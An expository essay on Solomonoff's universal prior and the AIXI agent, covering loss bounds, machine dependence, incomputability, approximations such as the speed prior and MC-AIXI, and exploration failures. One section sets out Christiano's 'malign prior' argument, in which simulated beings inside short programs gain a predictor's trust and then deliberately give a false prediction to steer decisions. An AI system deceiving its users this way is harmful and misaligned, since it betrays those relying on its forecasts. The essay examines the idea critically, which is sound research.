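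The mixture's loss can exceed that of any of its hypotheses only by a fixed amount, and the proof takes two lines. For any hypothesis ν and any sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x), since ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms that includes this one

and so −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(ν)

With the universal weights, the right-hand side is K(ν). In the toy case, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of "all ones" by more than 2 bits, or that of "fair coin" by more than 3 bits, however long the sequence. The bound holds for every sequence, even if ν is false or the data come from an uncomputable source. So whenever some computable method predicts well, the universal prior does almost as well, which is why Sterkenburg treats the bound as a guarantee of optimality.

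The bound also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a program prints the sequence exactly, so that its loss is zero. Each time the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most K(ν) times. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the mixture makes at most 1,000 such mistakes in an infinite future. Leike and Hutter cite a bound of this kind as the main reason the universal prior suits prediction. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so one could come at a very bad time.

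### Convergence

Besides limiting the total loss, one can ask whether the predictions eventually become right. If the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, then with μ-probability one,

ξ(next digit | data so far) − μ(next digit | data so far) tends to 0

This follows from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the universal prior's list of hypotheses contains every computable distribution.

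Convergence applies to general laws as well as individual digits. In a computable world where all ravens are black, the universal prior's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1. However, Leike and Hutter proved that seeing a black raven sometimes lowers this probability. Leike defends the result with an example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so seeing one is evidence for the world where not all ravens are black.

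The universal prior may predict well even when the true hypothesis isn't on its list. If a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number, the prior assigns probability zero to that exact long-run frequency. But some computable numbers are arbitrarily close to it, and hypotheses that use them predict the tosses nearly as well as the true one would. Leike shows that the fraction of the time the prior's forecasts of the near future are wrong then approaches zero.

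### Changing the machine

All of these guarantees hold for every universal machine, but K depends on which one is used. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, it can run V's programs with the help of an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x produces a program for x on U. Therefore, for every string x,

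K on U ≤ K on V + c

The same argument works in the other direction with its own constant, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This result is the *invariance theorem*. It implies that the loss bound also changes by at most a constant.

In the toy case, suppose that "all ones" takes 10 bits on another machine instead of 2, while the other two programs stay the same length. After four ones, "all ones" has weight 1/1024 and the fair coin has weight 1/128, so the next digit is a one with probability 5/9, or about 0.56.

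| Ones seen so far | Probability of another one, 2-bit program | Probability of another one, 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.556 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.833 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.985 |

With the 10-bit program, the prior needs eight more observations to reach 0.985. Each observation halves the fair coin's weight, which makes up for one of the eight extra bits. A predictor that sees the next digit whatever it does can therefore recover from a poor choice of machine by making more observations.

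### AIXI

An agent needs a prior over environments, which respond to what it does. The definition changes only slightly. A program now receives the agent's actions as a second input and prints observations and rewards, and it can't use an action before the agent has taken it. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as the agent that maximises expected reward under this prior:

π* = the policy π that maximises the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν

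AIXI updates its weights and plans ahead like any other Bayesian agent, and it gives zero weight to any program whose output contradicts the history. Its designer doesn't have to tell it which features of the world matter. Strictly speaking, there are many AIXIs, because the definition doesn't specify which universal machine to use or how to choose between equally good actions.

The earlier theorem that a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy applies to AIXI in every computable environment. Researchers call this *on-policy convergence*. If the agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ, then with probability one,

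V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) tends to 0

Leike's proof uses the fact that value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, the scaled sum of discounted rewards. The values under two distributions over the agent's future can therefore differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities the distributions assign to any event. Because the true environment has positive weight, Blackwell and Dubins' theorem implies that this difference tends to 0 for the future under π.

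Whether AIXI finds a good policy can still depend on a single bit. In the two-lever example, suppose that the program for "the second lever always gives 1" is k bits longer than the program for "it always gives 0". If these are the only hypotheses, p = 1/(1 + 2^k). With a discount factor of 0.9 and no danger of jamming, the agent tries the second lever only if p exceeds 1/11. It therefore tries the lever when k = 3 (p = 1/9) but never does when k = 4 (p = 1/17), and its estimate of its own value is still exactly right in the second case. A predictor would need only about one more observation to make up for the extra bit, but AIXI has no invariance theorem to limit the bit's effect, as a later section explains.

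### Is it neutral?

Li and Vitányi's standard textbook, quoted by Sterkenburg, suggests that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. This ambitious claim has some basis, because the universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Whether it divides its weight neutrally among these hypotheses depends on the constant in the invariance theorem.

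That constant can be large. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists the lengths of the shortest known programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules. Depending on the language, they include 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. The longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, longer than the shortest, so two priors based on these languages could differ by a factor of 2⁷²⁰ in the weight they give to the same simple universe. By the loss bound, this difference would add at most 720 bits to a predictor's total loss, which is small compared with a lifetime of data but large compared with a short experiment.

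Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per digit that two fixed machines assign to a sequence converge as the sequence grows. But if one fixes the sequence first, one can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. All the data that people have collected so far form one finite string, and some universal machine has a very short program for it. He also notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

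For example, compare two hypotheses about Goodman's emeralds, that every emerald is green and that the first million are green and the rest are blue. Both predict the first million perfectly, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights until the agent has seen more than a million emeralds. Until then, the agent favors whichever hypothesis has the shorter program on the chosen machine.

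One response is to look for a machine that is natural in some mathematical sense, as Markus Müller did in 2010. As Leike describes it, Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which is higher if the required interpreter is shorter. Suppose a process moves at random from machine to machine according to these probabilities. If the time it spent at each machine settled into fixed proportions, those proportions would provide weights for the machines, and nobody would have to choose between them. Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists, and Leike calls the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

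A more modest idea is to accept a machine only if a short interpreter can run it on some reference machine, and another short interpreter can run the reference machine on it. This would exclude a machine with a strange world built into it. But someone still has to choose the reference machine, as Leike concedes. In practice people would choose something like an ordinary programming language. That may be sensible, because such languages suit the world people live in, but this is itself a belief about the world.

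### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Even if the choice of machine is settled, the universal prior may not explain why simplicity is a good guide. Sterkenburg's argument begins with the coin tosses in Solomonoff's definition. If the coin is fair, programs of the same length are equally likely, and shorter programs are more likely than longer ones. If the coin lands on 1 two-thirds of the time, the program 111 has probability 8/27 and the program 000 only 1/27, although both are three bits long. But across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin generates exactly the same class of priors as the fair one, so a prior that appears to favor short programs under one description may appear to favor something else under another.

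Sterkenburg's main objection is that the proofs of the loss bound and of convergence use only the fact that ν has positive weight. Both results would still hold if the weights followed the alphabetical order of the programs' names, as long as none was zero and they added up to no more than 1. He concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why the universal prior predicts well.

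There is a mathematical reply. Any other weights w that a program could compute define a code for the hypotheses, with shorter codes for those given more weight. A universal machine can use that code, so K(ν) exceeds −log₂ w(ν) by at most a constant. The loss bound guaranteed by the universal weights is therefore never worse than the bound from w by more than that constant, and for some hypotheses it can be better by an unlimited amount. This gives 2^(−K) a special status that alphabetical order lacks. But the constant depends on the machine and on w, so it may exceed any advantage that matters over a human lifetime. Nor does a good guarantee for every hypothesis imply that the simpler ones are more often true.

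Advocates also appeal to evidence from machine learning. Mingard and colleagues, whose 2025 work Sterkenburg discusses, chose a neural network's parameters at random and found that it computed functions with short descriptions far more often than others. The probability of a function roughly tracked 2^(−complexity), where they measured complexity with a standard compression algorithm. If real data are also simple in this sense, that would help to explain why such networks generalise well. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method.

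Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but denies that the universal prior explains it. Any probability distribution corresponds to some code in which probable things have short descriptions, so every learner has a simplicity bias by some measure. Mingard and colleagues found that one particular bias suits one broad kind of data, and he thinks the useful work is to find out which kinds of data it suits.

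The theory still has supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes Universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence and "theoretically well understood". One can accept much of this and still agree with Sterkenburg, because the theory describes precisely what follows from a simplicity-weighted prior but doesn't establish that the world is simple. If the world is simple on the chosen machine, K(μ) is small and the agent learns to predict quickly.

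### Could simple hypotheses contain agents?

Someone who is happy to favour short programs might still worry about what some of them compute. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that these programs could contain intelligent beings who have a reason to distort the prior's predictions.

As Xu sets out the argument, a short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and the universal prior penalises a program for its length but not its running time. Life might evolve in that universe and work out that people elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions. The program outputs part of the universe, and these beings could make that part match what those people observe. Once the program had gained weight by predicting well, the beings could make it give a false prediction when that served their purposes. The deception adds nothing to the program's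 length, because the beings decide on it themselves. The loss bound doesn't exclude it either, since one disastrous error may add only a few bits of loss. Xu guesses that such a universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, whereas the observations surrounding an important decision contain at least a million bytes.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the beings can't know which part of their universe the program prints, so intelligence won't improve their guesses. Christiano replies that they could write their message in many places at once, and that a program is also unlikely to print the readings of an ordinary camera. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that beings inside a computable program can't simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. Real users would need an approximation, probably one that favours fast programs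 over slow simulations of universes. A commenter answers that an expert can manipulate a government without simulating it.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moved from scepticism to partial agreement. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. An honest hypothesis must therefore use bits to locate the predictor's sensors, while beings who seek out decision-makers get much of that information without extra bits. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The beings' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. Their hypothesis would also lose weight each time an expected intervention failed to happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", which seems reasonable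 because the argument is still informal and depends on so many conditions.

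## Why can the universal prior not be computed, and what can replace it?

An agent that used the universal prior would need to know the prior's weights and predictions, which no program can calculate. The basic obstacle is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that applies H to its own text, runs forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

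Kolmogorov complexity, K, has the same problem. To show that the shortest program for a string has 500 bits, one must rule out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running after a billion steps. They may run forever, or they may be about to print the string. No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search through all strings and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That longer program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

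An algorithm can still approximate the universal prior from below. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round, and adds 2^(−length) to a running total for each program whose output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it. A quantity that can be approximated in this way is called *lower semicomputable*. However, one can never tell from the total how far below M(x) it still is.

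### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable prior can learn as much as the universal prior. He was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he said should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable.

Take any computable predictor p, and build a sequence one digit at a time by the rule

next digit = 1 if p gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise

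Because p is computable, the sequence is too. But p gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss after n digits is at least n bits, no better than if it gave every digit a probability of exactly 1/2. A program that computes the sequence can predict each digit with certainty and have no loss, so p never learns this computable pattern.

Carnap's formula with λ = 2 is a simple example. It first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first digit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second digit is 1. The probability then returns to 1/2, so the third digit is 0. The sequence that defeats the formula is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. A better program would predict the alternation, but another sequence would defeat it. The program for that sequence consists of the predictor's code and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so it is barely longer than the predictor.

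The universal prior learns every computable pattern, so Putnam's argument is a second proof that it is uncomputable. This proof doesn't rely on simplicity, so it also applies to a mixture of all computable distributions, whatever their weights.

The argument proves that no computable method is universal. Its practical importance is more debatable, since the weather, for example, doesn't depend on what the forecaster predicts. But an opponent with a copy of the predictor could contradict its predictions, just as Putnam's rule does.

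### What the semicomputable version gives up

Solomonoff's prior, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, escapes the diagonal argument by weakening the second demand. The diagonal program has to determine each guess before it can reverse it. If it can only approximate an estimate from below, it may run forever without determining whether the estimate exceeds 1/2. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures includes programs that get stuck in this way, which is why it can contain its own mixture.

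This approach works for M(x), the probability of a whole sequence. But a forecast of the next digit is a ratio, M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). Estimates of the top and the bottom both rise, so the ratio may rise or fall. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that one can't approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, one could also compute the following sequence: write ones until the estimated probability of another one exceeds 1/2, then write a zero, and repeat. The estimate must eventually exceed 1/2 each time, because the predictor learns every computable pattern, including an endless run of ones. But the predictor then favours a one just before each of infinitely many zeros, so it never learns this sequence, even though the sequence is computable.

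The forecasts are only *limit computable*. Some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but the guesses may get worse before they get better, and there is no way to tell when they are close. Putnam's argument also rules out finding a best method among all the limit-computable ones. A machine with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether a program stops, could work out such a method's predictions and output the opposite. The same argument applies to stronger oracles, so no level of this hierarchy contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

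Sterkenburg also asks how someone would use a limit-computable predictor. The user can't wait forever and must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule says when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which never learns some computable patterns. If no computable rule says when to stop, it is hard to see in what sense the method could be carried out.

### Degrees of incomputability

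Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Whether a program ever stops is limit computable, which means that a second program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. It guesses "no" while the first program runs and switches to "yes" if the first program stops, so the guess changes at most once. Whether a program keeps printing digits forever is harder, because for every digit one must ask whether the next will ever come. No program can make guesses about this that settle on the right answer in every case.

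Leike and Hutter placed several versions of the universal prior on this scale in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), and did the same for agents in a companion paper, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). They argue that an ideal has to be at least limit computable, since otherwise an ordinary computer can't approximate it and it can't guide practical research.

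| Object | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Universal prior, M(x) | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| Its conditional probabilities (the forecasts) | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| The prior rescaled so that probabilities add up to 1 | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| The prior without programs that get stuck | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| AIXI as first defined, exact or near-optimal | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
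| AIXI with a revised definition of value, exact | Not computable; limit computable given a halting oracle |
| AIXI with a revised definition of value, near-optimal | Limit computable, but not computable on some universal machines |

The fourth row shows the drawback of repairing the prior by removing the stuck programs. This would leave a proper probability distribution, up to a constant factor, but it requires knowing which programs print forever. Rescaling is easier to compute because it keeps the stuck programs and only adjusts the totals.

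No version of AIXI is computable. The proof adapts Putnam's argument to an agent. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that simulates it and gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after it does anything else. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its expected value in this environment falls towards 0. But the environment has some positive prior weight w and no observation contradicts it, so AIXI should expect at least w from deviating. Once its expected value drops below w, AIXI has to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

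AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable for two reasons. The first is that actions can tie. If two actions have values of 0.7 and 0.6, good enough estimates will eventually separate them. If both have a value of exactly 0.7, the estimates stay close forever, and the agent never finds out whether the values are equal or slightly different. The choice between tied actions doesn't matter, but detecting the tie is hard. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. It estimates each action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time, so little value is lost.

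The other difficulty is Hutter's definition of value over an infinite future. His formula counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, so evaluating it requires determining whether programs keep printing forever. It can also rank actions oddly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original formula ranks the second action higher because the reward of 1 belongs to a future that stops. Leike and Hutter's revised definition adds up rewards as they arrive, whether or not the future continues. Further steps can then never lower the total, so a program can approximate it from below.

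With both changes, a near-optimal AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine. This meets Leike and Hutter's standard, but Sterkenburg's question about when to stop calculating applies to actions as much as to forecasts, because a robot has to move before its calculations have converged.

### The grain of truth problem

Incomputability also undermines the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself isn't, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. The theorems that guarantee good predictions therefore don't apply in such a world.

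Game theorists had met this problem earlier. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", which roughly means it gives positive weight to what the others actually do. Since the others choose the best response to their own priors, the problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

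Small classes are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer, in which two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round, or forever, but defects permanently once either player has defected. If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies, the player's best response is also in the class. Large classes proved much harder to find, and several impossibility results followed. If each player chooses its move by simulating the other, for example, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

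A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, breaks this loop. Every machine in the class can query the oracle about whether a given machine, itself equipped with the oracle, will produce a given output with a probability above p. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which avoids the diagonal argument that would normally make such an oracle impossible. For example, a machine could query whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers are consistent.

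Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for reasonable priors over the class. Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing then converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. If they don't know the game, a similar result holds for players that add a form of exploration. The oracle can be limit computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published much of this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

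*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes the agent in its own hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that receive its actions from outside, whereas an embedded agent's hypotheses are whole universes that generate both its actions and its observations. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions, and its choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it may cooperate even though standard game theory recommends defecting.

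Such agents also need a class of universes that contains agents like them. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can supply one, but object that when a machine gets stuck, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, without regard to simplicity. Their alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal mixture, whose hypotheses may consult the same oracle. Stuck machines then contribute nothing, as in Solomonoff's prior. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

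These constructions answer the objection that an ideal agent can't consistently believe that others like it exist, but they don't make the agent any easier to build. They guarantee accurate predictions only for the actions the agents take, as AIXI's on-policy convergence does.

### Limiting time

The most direct way to get a computable replacement is to limit how long programs may run. Hutter proposed a time-bounded version of AIXI, usually written AIXI*tl*, together with the original. It considers every program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a program never overestimates its value. In each cycle, it runs all the programs that pass this test and takes the action with the highest estimate.

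Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the length limit l and time limit t, provided a short enough proof shows that the program never overestimates its expected reward. AIXI*tl* ignores programs without such a proof, however well they act. Each action also takes about t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is already about 10³⁰ for programs of only 100 bits, or about 12 bytes. AIXI*tl* shows that a computable agent can have an optimality guarantee, but nobody could run it on an interesting problem.

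Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) changes the weights instead of imposing a cut-off. Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed it in 2016 and proposed a variant that is easier to state:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) ÷ (time p takes to print x) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program that takes twice as long loses as much weight as one that is a bit longer. The two-line proof of the universal prior's loss bound carries over. If a program p prints the sequence, then

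total log loss on x ≤ length of p + log₂(time p takes to print x)

For a 1,000-bit program that needs n² steps to print n digits, the bound after a million digits is 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 bits. The second term, which comes from the program's running time, grows without limit but very slowly. Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that their variant also predicts well when the data are random, provided that a program can estimate the probabilities of the data in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

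Filan, Leike and Hutter gave an algorithm that computes a variant of the speed prior in doubly exponential time. A calculation that takes 2^(2^n) steps for a sequence of n digits would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps for ten digits. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the variant, though exponential time is enough if the data come from a polynomial-time program. Schmidhuber's original speed prior has better time bounds, but they proved only that it predicts deterministic sequences well, and left the random case open.

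A speed prior assumes that the world is quick to compute as well as simple to describe, which is a stronger assumption than the universal prior makes. Some people would welcome it anyway, because it penalises the slow simulated universes that the argument for a malign prior depends on.

### A version that ran

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter, Uther and Silver, 2011) describes the best-known working approximation. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over *context trees*, models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. An existing algorithm, context tree weighting, can efficiently average over an enormous number of these trees, giving simpler trees more weight. The approximation also replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

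They gave the same agent several small problems without telling it the rules. These included mazes, noughts and crosses, simplified poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable bias. The agent reached optimal or near-optimal play on the smaller problems, after tens of thousands of steps in a small grid and up to several million in poker. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it improved a great deal but still played far from perfectly.

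The experiment was a milestone for the theory because it showed that one could scale AIXI's definition down to something that learns. Deep learning has since performed far better. Two of the experiment's compromises are still instructive. A context tree can't represent most computable patterns, even with unlimited data, so the agent considered far fewer hypotheses than Solomonoff induction does. The agent also took some random actions during learning, at a rate that declined over time, instead of relying on its prior alone to make it explore.

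### Could universal prediction ever be fast?

A better algorithm might predict nearly as well as the universal prior in reasonable time, at least for data that an efficient process produced. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on whether there are *one-way functions*, which underlie much of cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be an example on ordinary computers, because recovering the primes from the product seems to take far longer.

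Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can do universal prediction on average. Given data from any efficient random process, it forecasts the continuation almost as well as someone who knew the process. The converse also holds, because Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later proved that any one-way function yields a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An algorithm that predicted the next digit could make this distinction, so no efficient algorithm can predict it.

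If such a generator and its seed together take 1,000 bits, the bound on the universal prior's mistakes implies that it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most about 1,000 times, however long the output is. An efficient predictor that doesn't know the seed does no better than guessing for as long as the generator stays secure, even when the universal prior can be almost certain of the next digit.

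The equivalence is a theorem, but nobody has proved whether one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe that they do, but a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. In 2020, Liu and Pass tied the question more closely to Solomonoff's theory by proving that one-way functions exist exactly when a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute for a noticeable share of random strings.

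If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient predictor is universal, even for efficiently generated data. Efficient predictors could still do well on the data people care about, most of which is not encrypted.

### Networks trained on random programs

One way to look for such predictors is to train them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran randomly generated programs on a small universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. When programs are drawn from a prior, the predictor with the lowest average log loss on their outputs is the Bayesian mixture under that prior, so training pushes the network toward that mixture. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has received so far.

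"Learning Universal Predictors" compared five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, each in three sizes, on sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks generally predicted better. Networks trained only on the outputs of random programs also transferred some of their skill to other families of sequences, including random sources with a limited memory and tasks based on formal grammars. This is evidence that the training teaches general strategies for finding patterns. The results can't show that the networks are close to the universal prior, because nobody can compute the prior for comparison.

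Suppose, though, that a network did come close. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the mixture's guarantee it would keep. They measure the gap η as the extra log loss, in bits, that the network suffers on data drawn from the mixture ξ. For an environment with prior weight w, they bound the network's total squared prediction error by about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

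The exact mixture has a similar bound without the second term. If η is only 0.01 bits in total and an environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Their proof uses an opening that one simple program always produces but to which the mixture assigns very low probability. After this opening, an altered predictor guesses the next N digits at random. On data from the mixture, this change barely worsens its average performance, because the opening hardly ever appears. But in the environment that always produces the opening, the predictor makes N worthless forecasts. With η = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million opening, N can be about 10,000.

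The extra error is much smaller on average. If the environment comes from the same prior as the training data, the expected extra error is at most 0.7 × η, or 0.007 in this example. A predictor can therefore score almost perfectly on a broad test and still fail badly in a rare environment. Li and Teng suggest training more on rare environments that matter. If a family of environments makes up a share s of the training data, the penalty for that family is of order η/s, however rare it was originally. But this requires deciding which environments matter, which amounts to choosing a prior.

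Putnam's argument limits these bounds. If a computable predictor had a finite gap to the full universal mixture over an infinite future, its total error would be finite in every computable environment. But its total error on its own diagonal sequence is infinite. For real networks, η can therefore stay finite only over a limited time or for a shorter list of programs.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that nobody can give both of the standard replies to the universal prior's two best-known problems at once. The first reply is that the prior's dependence on an arbitrary choice of machine matters little, because priors based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. The second is that one can approximate the prior even though it is uncomputable.

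The convergence theorem requires the two priors to give zero probability to the same events. Two universal priors meet this condition because the machines that define them can simulate each other, so each prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Different computable approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case they need not converge. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other gives probability zero, it must also give positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event approaches 1 as both receive the same evidence.

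Carnap's formula with λ = 2 is again an example. A second prior divides its weight equally between this formula and the hypothesis that the digits alternate, starting with 0. After ten alternating digits, the second prior gives the alternation hypothesis a probability of 0.9996, while the formula alone still gives the next digit a probability of 1/2. With more alternating digits, the probability of the alternation hypothesis rises further, and the formula's prediction stays near 1/2. Both priors can count as approximations to Solomonoff's prior, though neither looks much like one. Sterkenburg points out that the term excludes very little, because for any computable predictor one can pick a universal machine and finite limits that make the predictor count as an approximation.

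One possible reply is to accept only approximations that give zero probability to the same events, which would restore convergence. But this means ruling out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

One could also say that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximations only estimate it, much as a calculator that shows 3.14159 doesn't change the value of π. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior. He doubts that a physical agent can, because whatever it represents and acts on seems to be computable. His doubt is strongest for an agent that someone is about to build, because its designer can specify the universal prior, but the agent's behaviour will depend on the approximation.

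A more modest defence requires only good average performance over a limited period, rather than guaranteed convergence. If two networks both have a small gap to the same mixture, Li and Teng's results imply that their forecasts will usually be similar on data from that mixture. But the choice of machine still matters. If the interpreters between two machines are up to c bits long, the error bound for a network trained with one machine's prior and tested with the other's may multiply its gap by as much as 4^c, which is about a million even for c = 10.

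Subjective Bayesians can accept Neth's conclusion without much discomfort, since they never expected a prior to be free of assumptions.

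## Why can a universal prior stop an agent from exploring?

An agent with unlimited computing power that used the universal prior exactly would soon predict what it sees very well, but it might still explore too little. The agent with p = 0.05 never pulled the good lever because it gave that lever too little weight at the start. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but this does not guarantee that AIXI will eventually find the better lever in all of them. Hutter conjectured something close to such a guarantee, and the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved the conjecture false in 2010.

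### Orseau's result

An agent with policy π is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment μ of the class,

V(best policy for μ, μ) − V(π, μ) tends to 0

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value disappears over time, where both values count only future rewards. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time disappear, so a weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments, but Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is.

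Leike gives the full proof, which needs only a small change to the two levers. The first lever still gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling the second at time t now blocks both levers, and the agent gets 0 until the block ends. The block lasts long enough that the steps after it carry at most 1/t of the total discount weight. With γ = 0.9, that means 44 steps at time 100 and 66 steps at time 1,000. We call this environment μ and its prior weight w.

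Suppose AIXI pulled the second lever in μ infinitely often. Whenever it did so at a time t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so the value it expects at these times would shrink towards 0. But μ has predicted every observation with certainty, so μ's weight never falls below w, and the first lever is worth 0.5 in μ. AIXI can therefore always expect at least 0.5 × w from staying with the first lever. Since it maximises expected value, the value it expects can't shrink towards 0. So there must be a time t₀ after which AIXI never pulls the second lever.

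AIXI has made no mistake so far, because the second lever is worthless in μ. Another environment, ν, is identical to μ until t₀, but after that its second lever gives a reward of 1 at every pull. ν is also computable, since its program only has to contain the number t₀. AIXI sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. In ν, it gets a reward of 0.5 forever when it could have had 1, and it never finds out because it no longer pulls the lever that changed.

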